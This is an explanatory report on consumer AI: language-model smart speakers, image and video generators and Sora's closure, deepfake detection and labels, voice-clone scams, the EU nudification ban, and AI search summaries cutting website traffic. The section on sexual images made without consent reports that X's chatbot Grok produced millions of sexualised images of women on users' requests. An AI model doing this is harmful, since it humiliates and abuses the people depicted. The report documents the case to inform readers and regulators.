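About a third of American adults have a smart speaker, such as an Amazon Echo. The first Echo appeared eight years before ChatGPT, but most smart-speaker owners came to use them for a few simple requests. Amazon, Google and Apple are now rebuilding their assistants around language models. The new versions can handle much more natural speech, though some have been slower and less reliable at basic tasks such as switching on a light.

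### How the older assistants worked

A smart speaker's microphones are normally always on, but the speaker doesn't send out everything they pick up. A small program on the device checks the most recent sound for a wake word, such as "Alexa". If the match is close enough, the speaker lights up and starts streaming audio to the company's servers. If engineers accept too loose a match, the speaker records conversations that weren't meant for it, but if they require too close a match, it doesn't respond when its owner says the wake word.

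On the server, speech recognition software converts the audio into text by finding the most likely words for the sounds. Another program then matches the text to one command on a fixed list and picks out the details the command needs. In "turn on the kitchen sink light", the command is "turn on" and the detail is the name of the device. The software finds that name in the household's list of devices, sends the signal and plays a reply.

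Alexa's older software would probably have responded with an apology to a request such as "Alexa, turn on the light over the sink and set the thermostat to 72." The request contains two commands, and the software was designed to take one at a time. It also wouldn't have recognized "the light over the sink" if the owner had registered the device as "kitchen sink light". The owner would have had to say "Alexa, turn on the kitchen sink light", wait, and then say "Alexa, set the thermostat to 72 degrees". Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed*, a review by Daniel Wroclawski based on several weeks of use at home, describes both limits and calls the old commands "almost-robotic".

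Requests for music, timers and the weather mostly avoided these problems. There are only a few ways to ask for a ten-minute timer, and no device names to remember. These requests also suited people whose hands were wet or full. For more ambitious requests, people had to guess what the speaker could do because it had no menu, and after a few failed requests in a row they had little reason to keep trying.

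### The same request with a language model

Alexa+ still needs a wake word and still has to work out what the person said. The main change is that a language model then handles the request. In outline, the model receives the request along with information about the household's devices and the services it can use. If the person asks to change the lighting and the temperature, for example, the model writes two instructions that ordinary software can run, one to switch on "kitchen sink light" and one to set the thermostat to 72. The software carries them out and reports back, and the model writes a reply.

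The model has learned from its training text that "the light over the sink" and "kitchen sink light" probably mean the same thing, so nobody has to program the link. When Wroclawski said it was really damp in the bathroom, Alexa+ turned on the extractor fan. It also used a spoken description to set up a routine that switched on his garden lights when a camera detected movement at night. With the old Alexa, he would have built that routine in the app from "if, then" rules and checkboxes.

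The model connects to other services through groups of software and instructions that Amazon calls "experts". Amazon says they let Alexa+ work with tens of thousands of services and devices, such as Philips Hue lights and the restaurant booking service OpenTable. The company also describes Alexa+ finding a repair firm on the web and arranging a visit for a broken oven without the user supervising it.

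Wroclawski's results with outside services were mixed. Alexa+ booked a table at an Italian restaurant without trouble, but when he ordered an Uber, it got both the pickup address and the destination wrong. It gave his home address correctly when he asked afterwards, so the information was available and the error occurred somewhere between the model and the booking.

### Simple commands got less reliable

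A language model writes its instructions one token at a time, which usually takes longer than matching a command to a list. It also works with probabilities, so a request that succeeded yesterday can fail today. Small failure rates are noticeable in a home. In a household that gives ten commands a day, an assistant that gets 98% of them right will fail about once every five days.

For weeks, Alexa+ couldn't operate a motorised curtain in Wroclawski's kitchen that was already in his Alexa app, although Apple's much less capable Siri could. Alexa+ found a pie recipe he had uploaded, but needed prompting to find it again two weeks later. It also gave the wrong day for a snowstorm. The older Alexa made mistakes too, and Wroclawski had been moving his home away from it because it had become less reliable. He still judged Alexa+ to be much better.

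Google's new assistant drew stronger complaints. Google began replacing Google Assistant with Gemini for Home in the autumn of 2025. In *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users*, Steele (2026) wrote that people had mostly complained about the change. Users were still complaining about missing and broken features in August 2026, according to TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’*.

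Gemini sometimes failed at basic requests. When someone asked it to turn lights back on moments after turning them off, it could lose track of which lights they meant. When asked to stop the music, it sometimes wrongly said that nothing was playing. *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and fixes* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that Google fixed both bugs in late November and finished rolling out faster responses to common commands.

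Opinions improved at about the same time. One Reddit user quoted by Steele said the speed update had taken their speakers from "unusable to usable". Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, described early problems and then a dramatic improvement, even on old speakers, although one cheap smart plug stopped working. These are impressions rather than timed tests, and they come from enthusiasts, who own more connected devices than most people.

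It is also hard to compare Gemini fairly with Google Assistant because Google removed features from Assistant in 2024 and 2025, so the 2026 version is not Assistant at its best. Some users suspect that Google weakened Assistant to make Gemini look better, but there is no proof of that motive.

### Where the three assistants stood in late 2026

Amazon began rolling out Alexa+ slowly in March 2025, and by February 2026 it was open to every customer in the United States. Prime members pay nothing extra for it, so many Echo owners could switch without buying anything new. Early access in Japan began on 29 October 2026, and ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026) gave the eventual price there as ¥3,000 a month, free for Prime members.

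Neither Amazon's count of 600 million devices nor its user figure for Alexa for Shopping shows how many people talk to Alexa+ at home. Amazon claims that Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million users in a year, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026). That tool also runs on Amazon's website and in its shopping app, so many of those people may never have spoken to it.

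Gemini for Home was still in early access at the end of November 2026. It works on every speaker Google has made, including the original Google Home, though the oldest models can't run Gemini Live, its mode for longer conversations. Support on other companies' speakers is inconsistent. Grush's Lenovo and JBL displays kept running Assistant after he upgraded, and the JBL began failing more often at searches. He advised owners of Sonos speakers to wait, because switching can break the speakers' special commands.

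Google will retire Assistant on home devices on 2 August 2027 (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*). Until then, people can choose when to upgrade, but they can't go back afterwards. From that date, anyone who still talks to a Google speaker will be using generative AI, whether or not they want to.

Apple was furthest behind on speakers. Its rebuilt assistant, Siri AI, was available by late September 2026 on newer iPhones, iPads, Macs, watches and headsets (Christoffel, *Siri AI is available on newer Apple devices only*, 2026). The new HomePod mini 2 speaker went on sale on 30 October without it, and a software update two weeks later didn't add it. MacRumors' *Siri AI Still Not Enabled on HomePod Mini 2* (2026) explained that the speaker has 2 gigabytes of memory, while Siri AI needs at least 8. Requests that draw on personal information will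 need a nearby iPhone or iPad that can run Siri AI.

### Many owners, few uses

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 35% of American adults had a smart speaker, up from 25% in June 2019. Edison Research's yearly Infinite Dial survey, which covers Americans aged 12 and over, found 27% in early 2020 and 35% in 2022. The surveys differ in methods and age ranges, but together they suggest that ownership grew quickly until about 2022 and barely grew after that.

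Other AI devices are less common. Gottfried and colleagues asked whether people had a doorbell, thermostat or vacuum cleaner, then whether it used AI, with examples of what using AI might mean.

| Device | Share of US adults who have one | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Smart speaker | 35% | Interprets spoken requests |
| Doorbell with AI | 18% | Recognises a person or package and sends an alert |
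| Robot vacuum with AI | 13% | Works out a room's layout and avoids objects |
| Thermostat with AI | 11% | Learns when the household wants heating or cooling |

The last three need little attention once installed. A thermostat can adjust the temperature for years without anyone thinking of it as AI, and another 4% of adults weren't sure whether theirs used AI. People in their thirties and forties are the most likely to have smart speakers, doorbells and thermostats, perhaps because more of them own a home or have children at home.

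Japan appears to have far fewer speaker owners. Amazon launched Alexa there in 2017 and says only that it has millions of Japanese customers. Even nine million Alexa customers would be about 7% of the population, though one customer may represent a whole household, and other companies also sell speakers.

At a press event in October 2026, Amazon said Japanese customers had interacted with Alexa nearly 30 billion times over three years, according to *生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026), a Japanese news site's account of the event. In the latest year, Alexa carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions and played over 520 million hours of music.

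If Amazon had nine million customers in Japan, each would have averaged about three interactions a day and a little over an hour of music a week. With fewer customers, the averages would be higher. Smart-home actions would make up roughly a quarter of all interactions if use was steady over the three years and each action came from a separate request, though one request can switch off several lights. Amazon gave alarms, weather, music, video, family calls, lights and air conditioning as everyday examples.

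These figures come from the company and describe the older Alexa. They suggest that people used it often but for a narrow set of jobs, most of which a radio, a kitchen timer or a wall switch could already do. Doing these jobs by voice is convenient, especially for someone who has trouble reaching a switch, but it is a small change for a device that so many households own. Ownership figures don't show whether a household uses its speaker only for these jobs, has reorganised its day around it, or unplugged it a year ago.

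When Pew asked Americans for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and only 2% named virtual assistants. By then, chatbots had reached 49% of adults in just over three years, while smart speakers had reached 35% in eleven years.

Language models may lead people to use the speakers they already have for more things. Wroclawski began talking to his much more often after the upgrade to Alexa+, but his wife still used their kitchen display mainly as a television. The number of speakers in the house didn't change, so a better test of Alexa+ would be whether owners are making new kinds of request six months after the upgrade.

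### Recordings and privacy settings

A smart speaker sometimes detects its wake word by mistake and records people who weren't talking to it. In 2019 Bloomberg reported that Amazon workers were listening to samples of Alexa recordings to improve the software, and it soon emerged that Google and Apple had similar programmes. All three companies then gave users more control over whether people could review their recordings.

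On 28 March 2025, Amazon removed one of its strongest privacy settings, which let some Echo models in the United States convert speech to text on the device and send Amazon only the text. Amazon began rolling out Alexa+ the same month, and said that its generative AI features needed the computing power of its servers. Owners can still tell Amazon not to keep recordings, but the audio must now be sent to Amazon for processing. Choosing not to keep recordings also stops Alexa from recognising individual voices.

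The new assistant also works better when people give it more information. Alexa+ can use what a customer has bought, watched and listened to, and Amazon encourages people to add family recipes, dietary needs, documents and emails from their children's school. Customers can review their interactions and change settings in a privacy dashboard, but this is of little use to guests, who may not know the speaker is there.

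When one person accepts Google's upgrade in the app, the assistant changes for everyone in the household, and nobody can switch back.

In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle US government charges that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for years and failed to delete data when parents asked. The company denied breaking the law.

Alexa+ is much easier for young children to use. The old Alexa regularly failed to understand Wroclawski's five-year-old son, who says "um", pauses and repeats words, whereas Alexa+ handled almost every request. It also gave him long answers with pictures and videos to questions such as how people make aeroplanes. Wroclawski was delighted, but he admitted he didn't know how aeroplanes are made, so he couldn't check the answer.

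## Tools that make images and video

Many people were using AI to alter live video well before ChatGPT appeared. When the pandemic moved meetings and family visits online, Zoom's count of daily meeting participants rose from about 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020 (someone who joined three calls counted three times). Zoom and its rivals could blur or replace the room behind a caller, remove background noise and caption speech live. The menus gave these features names like "blur background", so users had little reason to think of them as AI.

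To replace a background, a model classifies each pixel as person or room many times a second, and the software replaces the room pixels with a new picture. Hair and chair backs flicker when the model classifies them differently from one frame to the next. Engineers train noise-removal models on speech mixed with sounds such as barking until the models can recover the speech alone. Speech recognition produces captions, which a translation model can put into another language. In 2025 Google Meet added spoken translation that imitates the caller's voice.

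AI entered video editing just as quietly. The editing app CapCut has more than 800 million monthly users, according to Wallstreetcn's *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*. People open it to edit a video, and several of its most popular features, including background removal and automatic captions, use AI to reduce a ten-minute job to a single tap.

### From a written request to a picture

Most image generators use a method called diffusion. In training, a computer adds random speckle to captioned pictures, and a model learns to predict which speckle to remove. To make a new picture, the program starts with nothing but speckle and removes a little at a time over a few dozen steps. A numerical version of the user's request steers each step towards a picture that fits the request. A video generator works on many frames together, so that a dog that walks behind a tree looks like the same dog when it reappears.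 A ten-second clip at 24 frames a second has 240 frames, which is why video takes so much more computing than a still picture.

The image generator that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025 builds a picture piece by piece, much as a language model writes a sentence. It follows detailed instructions and spells words inside the picture better than earlier generators did.

That generator also changed who made AI images. In 2022 Midjourney's users had to join a chat server and learn which phrases produced good results, while in 2025 a ChatGPT user could upload a family photo and ask for a cartoon version. OpenAI said that more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in about the first week.

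Video took longer to become convincing, partly because most generators made silent clips until Google released Veo 3. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) introduced a model that generated video with matching dialogue and sound effects. By then, a short AI clip of someone talking could pass for phone footage.

### The rise and closure of the Sora app

OpenAI released the Sora app with that model on 30 September 2025. Users typed a description to get a short clip, which they could post to a feed like TikTok's. Michigan Public's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) described the app as an attempt to win some of the attention, and perhaps the advertising money, that short videos attract. Sora was invitation-only and at first ran only on iPhones, yet it reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT did.

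Sora's downloads then fell by 32% in December and by 45% in January, to 1.2 million, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's Sora app loses its steam just months after a terrific launch*, which used data from the research firm Appfigures. Those percentages imply about 3.2 million downloads in November and 2.2 million in December. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog pointed out that new apps normally do well over the holidays, because people receive phones as presents.

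Downloads count only new arrivals, so the number of users is a better test of whether people stopped using Sora. That number peaked at about a million and then fell to around 500,000, according to Wall Street Journal figures in The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. However, Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reported 4.7 million monthly users in March. Both can be right if the Journal's figure covers less than a month. If it covers a single day, the average monthly user opened the app about one day in nine.

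Sora also cost far more than it earned. The Journal estimated that it cost $1 million a day to run, but users had spent only $1.4 million in the app by early 2026, not counting ChatGPT subscriptions and payments from developers. Each clip took minutes to generate and required much more computing than text or images, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

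OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to concentrate its staff and scarce computing power on fewer products. OpenAI also decided against video generation in ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The app and website closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* said developers' access would end on 24 September. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* later reported that the company intended to bring Sora back.

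Sora's decline is good evidence that the novelty of a feed made entirely of AI clips wore off quickly. It is weaker evidence about AI video in general, because OpenAI might have kept Sora, even with the same audience, if it had cost less to run. The Chinese video generator Kling had 7.8 million monthly users in March, and the number of people making videos in Google's Gemini app was still growing that summer. But few people seem to have switched immediately from Sora to Kling, whose weekly users rose only 4%, or about 100,000, in the week after the announcement. CapCut's audience was about 170 times as large as Sora's. Its success suggests that AI video features last when they help with something people already do, such as editing a holiday video.

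### How many people make images and video

In Pew's February 2026 survey, 24% of American adults said they used chatbots to create or edit images or videos. That is about half of chatbot users, but well below the 42% of adults who use chatbots to search for information. The question combined images with video and, like Pew's main question about chatbots, did not specify a time period. It also missed people who use only a separate image or video generator or the AI tools in a photo editor.

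OpenAI reports that 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide in the second quarter of 2026 were about making, analysing or finding media. The share exceeded 10% in Brazil and Colombia. The share for making images alone is lower, and one picture can take several messages as the user asks for changes. It therefore seems that many people have tried making images, but that this is only a modest part of what they do with chatbots.

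People, particularly the young, disagree about how these tools affect creativity. Gottfried and colleagues found that 25% of adults under 30 thought chatbots helped their creativity and 20% thought chatbots hurt it, though the question covered every use of a chatbot, including writing.

### AI video in feeds, and how well people recognise it

Far more people watch AI video than make it. In late 2025 Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, opened a new YouTube account and examined the first 500 short videos YouTube showed it. Its researchers judged that 104, or 21%, were AI-made. YouTube adjusts its recommendations to what a person watches, so an established user might see a much higher or lower share. The researchers may also have missed the most convincing AI clips.

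People are poor at telling real media from fake. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined 56 papers with more than 86,000 participants. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time, and 57% for video, while guessing would be right about half the time. Most of those fakes were older than Veo 3 and Sora 2, so today's are probably harder to spot. But outside a study, people can check who posted a clip and whether anyone else filmed the event.

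People who struggle to recognize AI-made video also doubt genuine footage. Suppose 20 of every 100 clips in a feed are AI-made and a viewer judges 57% of each kind correctly. The viewer will suspect about 11 AI clips and about 34 real ones, so three-quarters of those suspicions will be wrong. Telling people to be more suspicious would help them catch more fakes but also make them reject more real videos.

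Public figures can exploit this doubt. In September 2025 President Donald Trump said that a video of someone throwing objects from a White House window was probably AI-made, although his press office had already indicated that it was real. Between 2020 and 2022, the political scientists Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natalia Bueno tested such denials on more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation regained some support if people had read about it, but generally not if people had seen it on video. Realistic AI video was not yet available to the public, so false denials of real video may have become more effective since then.

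### Voice and video scams

Scammers can now copy someone's voice from a short recording and use it to phone that person's parents and ask for money. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-made, they recognized clones only about 60% of the time.

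Criminals have also faked video calls. In early 2024 a Hong Kong employee of the engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a call in which the finance chief and other colleagues were all fakes.

It isn't clear how much AI has added to fraud overall. Americans reported losing nearly $3 billion to impostors in 2024, but that figure includes every kind of impersonation, and such scams were common long before voice cloning. The best defence for anyone who gets an urgent request for money is still to hang up and call the person back on a number they already have.

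### Do labels work?

There are three common ways to mark AI-made media. A visible label is the easiest to notice, but someone can crop it out or cover it. A signed record attached to the file, such as the industry standard Content Credentials, can show which program made the file, but it usually disappears when someone takes a screenshot or a platform converts the file. An invisible watermark slightly changes the pixels or sound and can survive some editing, but people need the right detector to find it.

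Since 2 August 2026, EU rules have required labels on deepfakes and machine-readable marks on AI-made content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Generators already on the market by then had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Faisal's *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (2026).

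In October 2025, before those rules applied, The Washington Post uploaded a Sora video carrying Content Credentials to eight social media platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was artificial, and it put the notice in the description, where few viewers would look. Platforms may do better now that EU law requires AI companies to mark their output.

Even a label that people notice may not undo a video's effect. The psychologists Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. The researchers warned some participants that the video was fake, but the confession influenced how even those who believed the warning judged the person's guilt.

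The absence of a label also doesn't prove that footage is real. Anyone can run a freely downloadable generator that adds no mark, and most genuine videos have no signed record either.

### Sexual images made without consent

A label does little for someone whose face appears in a fake sexual image, because the image can humiliate them even if every viewer knows it is fake. "Nudification" apps make such images from ordinary photos of clothed people, and mainstream products have made them too. Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photos. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days. The estimate included pictures of people in underwear or swimwear, and the group did not check whether those people had consented.

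Women in public life face this abuse far more often than men. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament, and four men to deepfake pornography. But only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed their portrait or biography beside a link to a nudification tool. Other matches were forum requests or leftover search results, some of which may never have led to an image.

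The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, while the EU has no fixed deadline. Shultz and colleagues argue that removal comes too late anyway, because victims usually have to find and report the images themselves.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

In May 2026, after the outrage over Grok, EU lawmakers agreed to ban the tools as well (Brussels Signal, *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules*, 2026). The ban has applied since 2 December. It covers AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent, and systems that make child sexual abuse material. Companies may not offer these systems in the EU, and people there may not use them.

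The ban also covers general-purpose generators sold without reasonable safety measures against such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

Nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the first day of the EU's ban (Mantzarlis, *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, 2026). The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. The only one that seemed to have closed was governed by Estonian law (NewsIreland.EU, *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online*, 2026). The first-day check shows that few operators closed in advance to avoid a fine, but it can't show whether the ban will work.

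Regulators may have more influence over the companies that help people find these sites. The European Commission announced in *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* that it had asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop the tools from spreading. Mantzarlis found that the sites also relied on services from Google and the internet company Cloudflare, and that Meta was running advertisements for the platform behind one of them.

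Proving a violation is difficult because the law depends on consent. Many sites ask users to tick a box confirming that the person in the photo has agreed, but users can lie. Mantzarlis tested ten sites with a realistic AI-generated picture to avoid using one of a real person. None refused it because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. Because the picture showed nobody real, the test couldn't establish that the sites had broken the law. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process photos, or legal permission to test the sites with real pictures donated for the purpose.

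## Searching for information and reading news

When Google shows an AI summary above its search results, people visit fewer of the websites it lists. In an experiment in early 2026, summaries cut clicks to outside sites by 38% on the searches where they appeared. Chatbots also reduce visits by answering questions that people would once have typed into a search engine. It is harder to tell how much of websites' lost traffic is due to AI, and whether the answers people now read instead are reliable.

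### One question, three routes

Suppose someone wants to know why cats purr. In an ordinary Google search, they get a list of links, choose one and read the answer on that site, which might be Wikipedia or a pet magazine.

For some Google searches, a version of the company's Gemini model writes a short answer from highly ranked web pages and links to some of them, according to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). Google decides which searches get these AI summaries and hasn't published its criteria. In spring 2025, computers showed up to three sources beside the summary, while phones might show none until the reader tapped "Show more" (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, 2026).

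A chatbot may answer entirely from what its model learned in training, or it may search the web first and cite what it finds. The user can then ask a follow-up question, such as whether purring always means that a cat is happy, without opening a website.

| Route | Who gets a visit | Who can earn money | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of links | The site the reader picks | Google, from ads beside the links; the site, from its own ads or subscriptions | The page's author, date and sources, and the other pages on the list |
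| AI search summary | Often no outside site | Google, from ads in or around the summary | The linked pages, if the reader opens them |
| Chatbot | Often no outside site | The chatbot company, from subscriptions or ads | The cited pages, if there are any |

When a commercial site loses a visit, it loses advertising income and a chance to sell a subscription. Wikipedia carries no ads, but it relies on some readers becoming donors and volunteer editors. The sums at stake are large, with search advertising in the United States bringing in $102.9 billion in 2024, according to *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026).

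### How many people get answers this way

Six in ten American adults say they read AI search summaries. In a later Pew report, Eddy's *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (2026), 77% say they come across them at least sometimes. The difference between the two figures doesn't measure growth, because people can come across a summary without reading it.

Far fewer people use chatbots for news. Gottfried and colleagues put the share at 13% of American adults. The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys news audiences in 48 markets every year. Its *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people worldwide use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. Use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of people called AI their main source of news.

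People who use chatbots for news tend to follow it closely already. Among the heaviest news consumers, 18% use chatbots this way, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. Chatbot news users most commonly ask follow-up questions, which 42% have done, and about a third use chatbots to get the latest news or to summarise it. They seem to be adding chatbots to their other sources more than replacing those sources.

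Abu-Fadel (2026) reported in *AI information gateway use grows, but audiences still reject AI-made news* that 38% of people across nine countries had used generative AI in the past week to get information of any kind, up from 24% in 2025. The 2025 survey covered only six countries, so the different mix of countries may account for some of the rise.

British estimates of how many people use AI for news differ especially widely. Ponsford (2026), in *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, reports the media regulator Ofcom's finding that one in five people use AI to access news. The Reuters Institute found that 4% use a chatbot for news each week. Including AI search summaries, or people who use AI for news less than once a week, would produce a much higher figure, which may explain the gap.

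### Do summaries reduce clicks?

Chapekis and colleagues at Pew analysed the browsing of 900 American adults who let software record it in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI summary. People clicked a search result on 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with a summary (26% of visits) than after a page without one (16%).

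These gaps don't prove that summaries discourage people from clicking. Google shows summaries more often for long queries and questions, and someone who asks how many millilitres are in a cup may never have intended to open a website. The researchers adjusted for the wording of each query and for each person's habits and still found the gaps, but they couldn't adjust for what the person wanted. They also collected the results pages on 10 and 11 April, after the searches, so they may have misjudged which searches had shown a summary.

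People seem to overestimate how often they check sources. In the Reuters Institute's six-country *Gen AI and News Report 2025*, a third of those who saw AI search answers said they consistently clicked through to the sources, but Pew's records suggest that hardly anyone does.

An experiment can separate the effect of an AI summary from the effect of the question. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 Americans who used Google in the Chrome browser on a computer, and had them install an extension that recorded their searches for two weeks. For 374 randomly chosen people, the extension also removed AI summaries and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google's normal pages. More than 95% of people in these two groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether they had.

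| Measure | Summaries left in place | Summaries removed |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google had a summary to show | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Share of those searches with no click to an outside site | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks to outside sites per search, where Google had no summary to show | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The last row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups behaved almost identically there. On the searches with summaries, 0.38 clicks instead of 0.61 is a 38% drop, which the economists later revised to 39.8% in an article for ProMarket. Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Summaries further down made no measurable difference, although Google may place them there for different kinds of questions.

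Google had a summary available for about 42% of searches. If clicks on the remaining searches stayed the same, summaries reduced clicks across all searches by about 16%. This reduction will grow if Google shows summaries more often. The increase from 18% of searches in Pew's data to 42% less than a year later suggests that it has been doing so, although the two figures come from different groups of people.

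The remaining 295 participants got AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search, for every query. Many uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. The rest clicked on even fewer websites, but they were probably the people who liked AI answers most. The experiment is by far the best evidence on clicks, but it covers active computer users recruited through Prolific, not people searching on phones.

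### Google's reply

Google disputes that websites are losing search traffic overall. In August 2025 its head of search, Liz Reid, wrote that total clicks from Google's ordinary results to websites had been relatively stable over the previous year. She also wrote that the clicks had improved in quality, meaning that fewer people came straight back to the search page. Google didn't publish the numbers behind either statement. According to PPC Land, it has dismissed outside studies, saying they used flawed methods, unsuitable time frames and unrepresentative searches.

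Total clicks could hold steady while clicks per search fell if people searched more. To make up for a 16% fall, they would need to search nearly a fifth more. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches between people who saw summaries and people who didn't. They also found no difference in satisfaction, in how long people stayed on the sites they visited or in how often they left immediately.

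The results on quality are direct evidence against Google's claim. The result on the number of searches is weaker evidence, because Americans had been seeing AI summaries for more than a year and a half by January 2026, and two weeks without them may be too short to change how often someone searches Google.

Google could settle the question by publishing its records of monthly clicks to outside sites, excluding ads and its own services, broken down by country, type of site, and whether the search showed a summary. A year-long experiment that withheld summaries from a random group of users would be even better, because it would measure both clicks per search and the number of searches.

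A steady total could still mean large losses, because clicks should have grown if search use was growing anyway. Some sites may also gain while others lose. A study that Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite found more comments on the discussion site Reddit after AI summaries arrived, and Reddit is one of the sources the summaries cite most.

### Wikipedia

Google introduced summaries to all American users in May 2024 but didn't begin to do so in the European Union until early 2025. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan used this delay to compare about half a million English Wikipedia articles with their German versions, and ran a similar comparison with French.

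Before May 2024, the English articles in the German comparison received an average of 4,222 visits a month from search engines. From May to December they received 3,559, a fall of 15.7%, while visits to the German versions fell by 10.8%. The English articles therefore had about 5.5% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend. The same comparison with French gives 4.8%. The economists estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

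By this estimate, AI summaries did not cause roughly two-thirds of the English decline, because it happened in German too. Chatbots and the time of year may have contributed in both languages, since the later period included the summer. The choice of articles could also exaggerate the fall. The sample included only articles with at least ten search visits in each of the five earlier months, which favours topics that were popular at the time and could then lose readers.

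The remaining 5% is an effect of summaries only if no other change affected English readers differently. Faster growth in ChatGPT use among English speakers that year, for example, would produce the same gap. But the effect on searches that did show a summary was probably well above 5%, because only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States and many American searches showed no summary.

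### Questions that people take to chatbots

Chatbots can reduce visits to websites even if the search page doesn't change. Padilla and colleagues (2025) studied how people's Google searches changed after they started using a chatbot. According to *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026), informational searches, such as "why do cats purr", declined, but navigational ones, such as typing "BBC weather" to reach a site the person already knows, did not. People who were just spending less time online would probably have made fewer searches of both kinds, so this is good evidence that chatbots replaced some searches. However, people may also start using a chatbot when their need for information is changing, such as when they start a new job.

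Padilla and colleagues also found fewer visits to educational websites and to Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's release. To separate ChatGPT's effect from any general decline in such forums, they compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had little access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful.

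Stack Overflow's decline began before ChatGPT, however. The site already held answers to most common questions, and newcomers often complained that moderators closed their questions as duplicates. AI probably sped up a fall that would have continued anyway. When a programmer asks a chatbot instead of posting on the site, the answer stays in a private conversation where nobody else can find or correct it.

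### News websites

News publishers have reported some of the largest losses. The web analytics company Chartbeat found that visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by about a third in the year to November 2025. AI summaries are unlikely to explain all of this fall, because it is roughly twice what the experiment implies for all searches and Google leaves summaries off many searches about breaking news. The comparison also starts in an unusual month, November 2024, when the United States held a presidential election.

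News organisations were also losing audiences for other reasons. In 2026 social media and video networks overtook news organisations' websites and apps as a source of news, by 54% to 51%, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026). Interest in news also fell in many countries, as Advanced Television reported in *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Readers who have moved to TikTok or stopped following the news no longer search for it, regardless of what Google shows on its results page.

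The decline in click rates may have slowed. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) found that rates stopped falling in early 2026, but Seer is a marketing agency and its data come from 53 brands rather than news sites.

### How accurate are chatbots on the news?

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC carried out the largest test of chatbots' news answers. For the EBU's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether they kept opinion separate from fact. The questions included "What is the Ukraine minerals deal?", according to the German broadcaster DW, which took part.

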